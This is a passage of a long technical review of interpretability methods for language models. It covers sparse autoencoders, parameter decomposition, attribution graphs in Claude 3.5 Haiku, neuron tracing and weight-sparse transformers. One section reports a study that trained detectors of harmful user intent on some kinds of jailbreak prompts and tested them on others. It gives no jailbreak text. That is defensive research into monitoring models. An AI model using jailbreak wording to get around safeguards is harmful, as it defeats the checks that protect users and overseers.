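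A larger dictionary can reduce the error, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with enough latents could assign one to every example in its training data, leaving almost no error and explaining nothing. Newer designs have reduced the error without using more latents at a time, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether an autoencoder is useful. Some of the error may also remain with any dictionary of this kind, because earlier work by Joshua Engels and colleagues found that not all of it breaks down into further directions.

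Researchers who study a model through its latents often add the reconstruction error back as an unlabelled term so that the model behaves normally. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a complete account of the model would have to explain that term too.

### Features that split and absorb one another

Larger dictionaries also split features more finely. A latent for mathematics may become separate latents for algebra and geometry. Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L", which a researcher can easily group. But splitting means that no dictionary size is obviously right.

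Absorption is worse because it makes a label wrong without any warning. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S failed to fire on "short", and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The second latent's direction was only slightly aligned with the direction for "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the missing information. Switching it off had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

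The sparsity penalty causes the autoencoder to merge features such as "short" and "starts with S", which always occur together on the word "short". Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and the penalty is α per unit of strength. Representing them with two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2α. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41α. In an experiment with four artificial features, the autoencoder found all four when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside another, the autoencoder learned a latent that merged the two.

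Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder the team tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer latents to fire, so enlarging the dictionary to reduce reconstruction error makes absorption worse. A later design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduces absorption by nesting dictionaries and training each to rebuild the activation on its own. If a general latent leaves gaps for specific latents to fill, the error rises in the smaller dictionaries that lack those specific latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind credit this design with substantial progress on absorption.

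### Different dictionaries from the same activations

If latents were the network's real parts, training the autoencoder again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each latent with its closest match in the other autoencoder and counted the latent as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

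Only 30% of latents were shared between runs for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any other run. Many of these had good explanations, so a single run misses some features that people could understand.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because the model and dictionary were smaller and the researchers compared only decoder directions. The paper's more useful finding is that the latents that did not reappear mostly responded to surface details, such as punctuation and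 word fragments, and that removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable latents also occupied roughly the same subspace in every run, even though their individual directions differed. This consistency helps show what information a layer holds, but it is less helpful for drawing a graph, because the nodes would change from run to run.

Researchers have made some progress in getting separate runs to agree. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from latents that recurred across runs, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the independence of the encoder and decoder, and reports that aligning them makes separate runs agree more. It also argues that an earlier remedy, archetypal autoencoders, looked stable only because the runs had the same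 initialization. Latents must agree across runs if they are the network's real parts, but agreement doesn't prove that they are, because the sparsity penalty could produce the same absorption in every run.

### Readable latents in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable latents show that a network has learned anything. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model labeled a sample of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge which tokens the latent fired on.

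In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that nothing in the input showed that two occurrences were the same word.

The structure likely comes from the text. Most words and topics are rare, and a random network may largely preserve this pattern, which the autoencoder can then find. However, latents in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at any depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

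A high score therefore shows that a latent tracks something in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it or uses it. The effect was weaker in small models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks. Researchers can still use automated labels, and comparing them with labels from a random network is a precaution that takes little effort. The same comparison would be a good test of neuron labels.

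### The harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues asked whether latents help with a practical task. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should work well in new situations. A detector that can use every activation has more chances to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

The team trained detectors to tell whether a user of a Gemma 2 chat model intended harm. The training prompts used some kinds of jailbreak, or wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, and the test prompts used other kinds. The data also included harmless requests containing harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals.

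A linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The best single latent could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could fit them and worked on similar prompts, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. Largely because of results like these, the DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

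Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that the experiment did not test whether a dictionary was complete. He argued that even if a dictionary split the activations perfectly into understandable latents, a detector using a few of them might still generalize no better than an ordinary probe. This seems right about detectors that use few latents. But the team also trained a probe on the whole reconstruction, and it too did significantly worse on new prompts than a probe on the original activations. That probe could use any number of latents, so the most likely explanation is that the reconstruction left out information about harmful intent.

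### Quantities that lie on curves

Some quantities do not fit the assumption behind standard autoencoders, which is that each feature is a direction and that moving further in that direction means having more of the feature. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026) gives a simple example using "mountain car", a simulation of a car in a valley.

The researchers trained a small network to predict the next image of a car on slopes from the current scene and a push to the left or right. They plotted the network's activations for images with the car in different places. The points formed a curve, with neighbouring car positions next to each other. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the slopes. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the activation passed through a region that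 the network does not normally use, and the image became garbled. Some of the straight lines crossed the curve again partway, and at those crossings the car suddenly appeared somewhere else.

A curve can be useful to a network because it lets a neuron detect positions in the middle of a range. Suppose a later neuron needs to fire only when the car is near the bottom of the valley. A neuron takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. If the positions lay on a straight line, any threshold would cut the line into two parts, so the neuron could detect "to the left of this point" but not "near this point". On an arc, a threshold can cut off a short stretch in the middle. Other quantities are represented on curves because they are cyclical. For example, language models arrange the months in a loop, which puts December beside January.

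An autoencoder can represent a curve only by breaking it into pieces. In a language model, Goodfire found a curved structure that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The latents that rebuild this curve have 23 labels, none of which mentions rhyme. The labels include words that begin with "Hor", the word "Corporate" and human evolutionary history. Goodfire picked this example to make the case for its own methods, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

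Curves may also explain part of why different random seeds produce different units. A curve can be cut into short pieces in many equally good ways, so two runs won't necessarily produce the same pieces. A better node for the graph would be the whole curve, with the position along it as the node's value.

### Splitting the weights instead

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the activations. It would not explain how the weights turn one set of activations into the next. Parameter decomposition addresses this by splitting up the weights themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three conditions for the components:

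1. They add up to the network's original weights.
2. As few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
3. Each is as simple as possible.

In practice, researchers build the components from pieces that each belong to one weight matrix. Each piece has two vectors, v and u. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and outputs u multiplied by the result. A piece resembles a neuron without its nonlinear function, but it doesn't have to correspond to any single neuron or attention head.

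The first condition alone allows many different splits. For example, a matrix that passes two numbers through unchanged can be split into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second, or into a piece that handles the direction (1, 1) and a piece that handles (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If the activations always point in one of those two diagonal directions, the first split needs both pieces every time, but the diagonal split needs only one, so the second condition favours it. The third condition rules out treating the entire network as one component, which would satisfy the other two.

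Successive versions of the method differ mainly in how they decide which components the model needs for a given input. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated each component's influence on the output. Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, compares it to "unmerging" a model, as though many specialized networks had been blended into one (*Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, The Cognitive Revolution). It worked on toy models but was hard to scale. The stochastic version trains a second network to predict which components the model can do without on each input, then tests the predictions by turning those components down by random amounts. It can handle somewhat larger models and is less sensitive to its settings. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applies it to GPT-2 small and identifies components for concepts such as golf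 and basketball.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an adversarial version called VPD. It turns down the supposedly unnecessary pieces in random ways, and also searches for the most damaging way to turn them down.

This strictness rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have one component for every training example, each designed to produce the right output when it is the only one switched on. It would reproduce the behaviour perfectly with one component per input, but would fail once the test left some of the other components on. If a component is unnecessary for an input, it can be on, off or halfway without affecting the output.

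The same requirement prevents splitting. In tests that varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, while transcoders used nearly all the units they were given.

### The largest network decomposed

VPD's main test was on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which appears to be the largest language model that anyone has decomposed under all three conditions. The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 are needed at each token position. Many of the pieces are easy to interpret. For example, one responds to forms of "to be", and another to words such as "and" and "but".

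The method also works on attention, where several heads may share one computation. In the model's second layer, several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one piece that spans these heads greatly reduced this behaviour in all of them, while removing most other pieces of the same kind had very little effect.

Much of the model remains unexplained. About 39 million of its parameters are in the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, which the researchers didn't decompose. The decomposition covers the other 28 million imperfectly. The original model has a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 when every piece is switched on. With only the pieces that VPD identifies as necessary for each input, the loss rises to 2.94, which is no better than the original model's loss after about 12% of its training compute.

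The "unnecessary" pieces can also matter a great deal in combination. KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, and is zero when they are identical. A 20-step search for a harmful combination of pieces to turn down raised it to 0.83. A 320-step search raised it to 40.2, which means the predictions were ruined. Perfect robustness may be unrealistic, because a search can add up tiny effects from thousands of pieces. But nobody yet knows how much robustness is needed for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

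Even one prediction can involve many pieces. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket. A set of 14 pieces reproduces this when all the others are off, but it fails completely in the adversarial test. The model also predicts a closing bracket after just "< u", and the set the researchers found for that prediction with adversarial testing has 162 pieces. They haven't worked out in detail how the pieces interact at the neurons' nonlinear functions, and they say they have not yet explained the network's computational graph.

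The developers were nevertheless optimistic about larger models, calling the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). An outside test in September was discouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B and one in Qwen-3-8B. A language model saw four passages on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% and 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. The team's own method scored 62% and 57%, so a test by someone without a competing method would be more convincing.

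Cao and colleagues also applied their method to all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small. These contain about 85 million weights, three times as many as VPD covered, and the method produced 442,368 pieces. It doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights, and it drops the tests that switch off unnecessary pieces in every combination. Instead, it trains a sparse autoencoder alongside the pieces and uses each latent to turn one piece on or off. The pieces are easier to read, but the training doesn't prevent the latents from splitting or absorbing one another.

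## Joining the units into a graph

Joining labelled units into a graph requires working out which units affect which others. One way is to read the connections off the weights. One unit writes a vector to the residual stream, a later unit reads the stream with another vector, and the dot product of the two gives the strength of their direct connection, which is the same for every input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried this on a unit that makes the model more likely to output the names of games. Many of the unit's strongest connections were hard to interpret or had no clear link with games.

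Millions of units share the residual stream, so they all overlap to some degree. As a result, two units that never fire together can have a large weight between them that never affects anything. Scaling each connection by how often its two units fire together removes many of these meaningless connections, but it also hides any unit that works by stopping another from firing.

Anthropic avoids the problem by drawing a separate graph for each prompt, showing only the units active on that prompt. OpenAI has instead trained new networks in which most weights are exactly zero, so few connections exist.

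### Replacing the MLP layers

Anthropic's method starts with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input rather than reconstructing the layer's activations. The transcoder's units can therefore replace the layer's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each unit reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, with x₃ as the residual stream, the calculation is:

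a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

The matrix E₃ turns the stream into one number per unit. JumpReLU then sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The D matrices turn the active units of layers 1, 2 and 3 into a prediction, ŷ₃, of the real MLP output. Training reduces the prediction error across all layers and penalizes using too many units.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder trained for it has 30 million units, of which about 235 are active at each token. Another transcoder, trained for an 18-layer research model, has 10 million units.

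Letting each unit write to several layers shortens the graph. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, each trained on one layer, produced a chain of seven steps in which every unit stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with a few units in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but the original model may actually have been strengthening the signal step by step.

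### A graph for one prompt

One test is to replace all of a model's MLP layers with the transcoder and check whether it still predicts the same next token. The 18-layer model did so on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases. Half is a good result given that errors in early layers affect every later one, but it is too low to treat the replacement as equivalent to the original model.

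For each prompt, the researchers therefore tie the replacement more closely to the original. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each earlier position), and hold these fixed. They also fix the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer. Finally, they add an error term at every layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there.

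The adjusted replacement gives exactly the original's output on this prompt, but this is no evidence that the transcoder is good. Even if the transcoder predicted nothing, the output would match because the error terms would supply everything it missed. The important measure is how much of the graph runs through readable units rather than error terms.

Fixing these quantities also makes the edges easy to compute. Each unit contributes its activation multiplied by a weight to another unit, whose total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 at an earlier token, and its output reaches a later unit through a head that gives that token 60% of its attention. If the weight along this path would be 0.5 with full attention, the contribution is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If the later unit also receives contributions of 1.1 and −0.2, its total input is 1.5,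 and it fires if that is above its threshold.

The nodes of the finished attribution graph are the active units, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph by estimating how much each node influences the output. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. Multiplying along a path then gives the influence of that path. If a "Digital" unit supplies 60% of the input to a "say D" unit, which supplies half of the input to the output, the influence along that path is 30%. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, the total over paths of every length is:

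A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers drop the nodes and edges with the least influence. For one prompt that called for an acronym, they published the graph at four settings. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining graph accounts for. Error terms and dropped nodes lower the score.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
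|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read at a glance therefore leaves out a lot. As a last step, a researcher simplifies it further by grouping similar nodes by hand. On a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three units responded to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. The acronym depended only on the word beginning with D, so the team treated the three units as one node. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough to replace this step. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as units that recognise a maths problem.

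### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One published graph shows how a model answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Some units respond to the exact numbers, some to their last digits and some to their approximate size. The graph then splits into parallel paths. On one path, a unit that fires when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 leads to units for "the sum ends in 5". Other paths combine the approximate sizes, with varying precision, and lead to units for a sum of around 92. Together these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

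None of the units performs the carrying step that schoolchildren learn for addition, and almost none represents the full answer until the last few layers.

The units for particular pairs of digits, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, are there because of a limit on what one unit can compute. A unit's total input, before the threshold, is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Write f(a, b) for this total. Then, for any such unit:

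f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a unit adds one contribution from each of two numbers and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. If it fires whenever the numbers sum to 5, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four contributions, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold too, and the unit also fires for a pair that doesn't sum to 5. No single unit can therefore detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. The network needs a layer of units for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, before it can have units for the last digit of the sum.

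To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of units at a time in the original model. Reversing the units for a last digit of 6 or 9 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size units had the opposite effect. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain only one of the model's two wrong last digits. With the "ends in 6" units reversed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. With the "ends in 9" units reversed, the same explanation predicts 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the division into paths better than they support any exact account of how the model handles the digits.

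Unlike most behaviour, the addition of small numbers can be tested exhaustively. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so the team could plot each unit's response to all of them and see exactly what it computes in this setting. The plots showed many mistakes in labels that the researchers had written from ordinary text. For instance, they had thought the unit for 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. If experts make such mistakes with arithmetic, labels for units connected with refusal or deception deserve less trust.

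In this small domain, most of the weights between units also made sense once the researchers kept only the units active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. The resulting graph covered addition in general instead of one sum. The researchers had some success with units for harmful requests too, but connections across all prompts were mostly hard to understand.

### How often the graphs help

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a wide range of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

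The successes are still informative. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, along with a memorised shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. If the model uses the Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated the California units they had found with a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

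More systematic tests had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one unit on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first unit from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which makes the graph a useful guide to what to test next. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the adjusted replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew steadily over further layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about a single step than about a long chain.

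### What the graphs leave out

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", but the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. Researchers already knew from older work on small transformers that some heads attend to the token that followed the current word the last time it appeared, but the graph doesn't show this mechanism. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

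Attention is hard to add to the graph because it depends on pairs of units. A head scores an earlier position by taking the dot product of a query, computed at the current position, and a key, computed at the earlier one. Explaining that score means considering every pairing of a unit at one position with a unit at the other. With 235 active units at each position, that is about 55,000 pairs for one head and two positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a way to compute these contributions and add them to the graphs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes this as progress but notes that the results are usually not simple, because a single attention computation tends to be spread over many heads.

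Error terms leave a different kind of gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data.

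The graph also omits inactive units, although it can matter that a unit stayed off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, units for familiar names suppress "can't answer" units. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to ask why the "can't answer" units stayed off, but they are hard to find among tens of millions of inactive units. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

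Each graph also covers only one output token. To explain a 300-token reply, a researcher would need 300 graphs, each of which takes the earlier tokens as given. One graph can sometimes reveal a plan that covers several tokens. In one couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit", tracing back from that word led to units for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found units for planned words in about half the poems they examined. But the method has no step for combining the graphs of a long reply into one account, and the nodes in one graph don't always appear in the next. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no unit that was active on all twelve.

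The shortcuts that make cross-layer graphs readable can also make them wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the method on a toy model of true-or-false logic whose mechanism the researchers already knew. The transcoder could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations, matching the model's behaviour without showing how the model produced it.

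### Tracing the neurons themselves

Error terms exist only because the transcoder is an approximation, so using the model's own neurons as nodes removes them. Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, with subject-verb agreement as the main task. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used four kinds of sentence, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each kind, they used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 to test it.

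They scored each circuit in two ways, both based on the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. For faithfulness, they replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average and measured how much of the gap remained. For completeness, they did the same to the units inside the circuit instead. Suppose the gap is 4 points in the intact model and 0 when every unit has its average value. If the gap is 3.6 when only the circuit is left intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If the gap is 0.4 when only the circuit is replaced, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

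About 200 neurons came close to those perfect scores, so circuits of neurons could be as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder units. Earlier studies had favoured autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices in those studies. Many measured an MLP layer after it had summed its neurons' outputs, and circuits built from those sums were about 100 times larger. Many also estimated each unit's importance with integrated gradients, which averages the effect of small changes at several points between two inputs and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which freezes the nonlinear steps, much as Anthropic does, and needs only one backward pass.

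Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoders clearly beat neurons. But their comparison discarded neurons with weak activations, and Arora and colleagues object that it did not test keeping the neurons and tracing them in the same way. The objection is fair, but subject-verb agreement is a narrow test, and it measures how few neurons a circuit needs, not whether anyone can read the circuit.

The results for edges are less encouraging. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. Even a circuit with a few hundred nodes can have far too many edges to follow.

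They also traced the question about Dallas in the chat version of the model. The automatic procedure returned 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups in a different model with different units. For five of the six groups, changing the activations altered the model's answer as expected. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions.

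The agreement between two models and two methods is good evidence that the Texas step is real. It is less informative about the other 234 neurons, and the researchers had already excluded 12 more by hand. They accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Tracing neurons doesn't solve the problem with attention, because RelP also holds the attention patterns fixed.

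### Training a network with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the tracing, by training transformers in which most of the weights are zero. An autoencoder is sparse in a different sense, because each unit is rarely active but may connect to everything. Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zero weights guarantee sparse interactions between units, without the meaningless connections that clutter other graphs.

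After every training step, a program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from or write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, a second program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

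On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict text equally well. Deleting only the circuit for a task badly damaged performance on that task, which shows that the model was using at least some of the circuit's nodes.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires positively on an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
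2. A head in a later layer uses the neuron that detects either type as its key. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the other neuron as its value, which is the information it copies to the current position. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark and a negative value a single one.

Here the graph explains the attention pattern, which Anthropic's original graphs could not do. The two neurons and the parts of the head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of them in the circuit, so a researcher who didn't know the task might have found this mechanism by following the weights.

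Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Part of a head detects opening brackets, and the head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Understanding this method lets us predict the model's errors. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore predict one closing bracket instead of two when a nested list is long.

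The sparse model does make the predicted error, and so do ordinary dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also made the sparse model close a simple list twice. Few results in the field are this convincing, because the researchers correctly predicted from a graph how the full model would fail on inputs outside the task.

This circuit is harder to isolate, however. The parts in the simplified description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

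Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Part of the reason is that modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

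Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping its total size fixed, makes the circuits smaller and the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

### From sparse models to models in use

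One objection is that this explains a new network rather than the one people use. Gao largely agrees, but considers the drawback worth accepting because the circuits are so clean. The paper suggests two ways sparse models might still help explain dense ones. The same kinds of circuit may appear in both, so researchers could learn what to look for from a series of readable models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3. Researchers could also train a sparse model to imitate a dense one, perhaps only on a narrow and important subject such as deception.

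Gao and colleagues took a first step toward training a sparse model to imitate a dense one, using what they call bridges. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They place a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. During training, they run hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and adjust the sparse model and the bridges until the hybrids predict nearly the same tokens as the dense model.

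A change to a readable node in the sparse model should then translate into a meaningful change in the dense one. The researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and altered the node in the sparse model that records the type of mark. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

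These results show that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and uses it. They don't show that it finds the opening mark the same way the sparse model does, or that its other computations match the sparse model's. Both tests used a four-layer model and a single node.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) took existing models, including GPT-2, and trained them further so that their heads attended to fewer tokens. The important attention connections before and after this training overlapped more than chance would predict, but the overlap was limited. The researchers consider this unsurprising because they aimed to reorganise the model into something simpler. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a simplified copy shows how the original model worked, since the two can behave alike but work differently.

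The method may also be hard to scale. Commenting on Leo Gao's forum post announcing the work (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it could reach larger circuits, such as the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve much more than two neurons and part of an attention head. The paper acknowledges that, even on optimistic assumptions, complex behaviour in capable models would produce enormous circuits, and that people may need automated tools to understand them.

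### Checks on the sparse circuits

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) questioned whether the small circuits are accurate even for the sparse models. Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller than those of dense models, with a clear difference on two of three tasks.

Drori then used the pruning program to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a phrase with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet the program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently assemble a mechanism from parts that the model uses for other things.

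Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every sentence given to the pruning program had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first method works when both people are the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have been using the first method. Drori ran the program 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original sentences. Many of these were small and readable but almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences, so they described a method that the model was not using.

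Drori pruned more harshly than OpenAI, setting unwanted nodes to zero instead of to their average value. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have had about 100 nodes. Drori criticizes the pruning, not sparse training, and the criticism applies less to the bracket circuit because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

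Studying the weights without pruning avoids the problem. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses language models to explain individual weights across all the training data instead of on one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia 70M. The zero weights need no explanation, so together with the explained weights they make up a large share of all the parameters.

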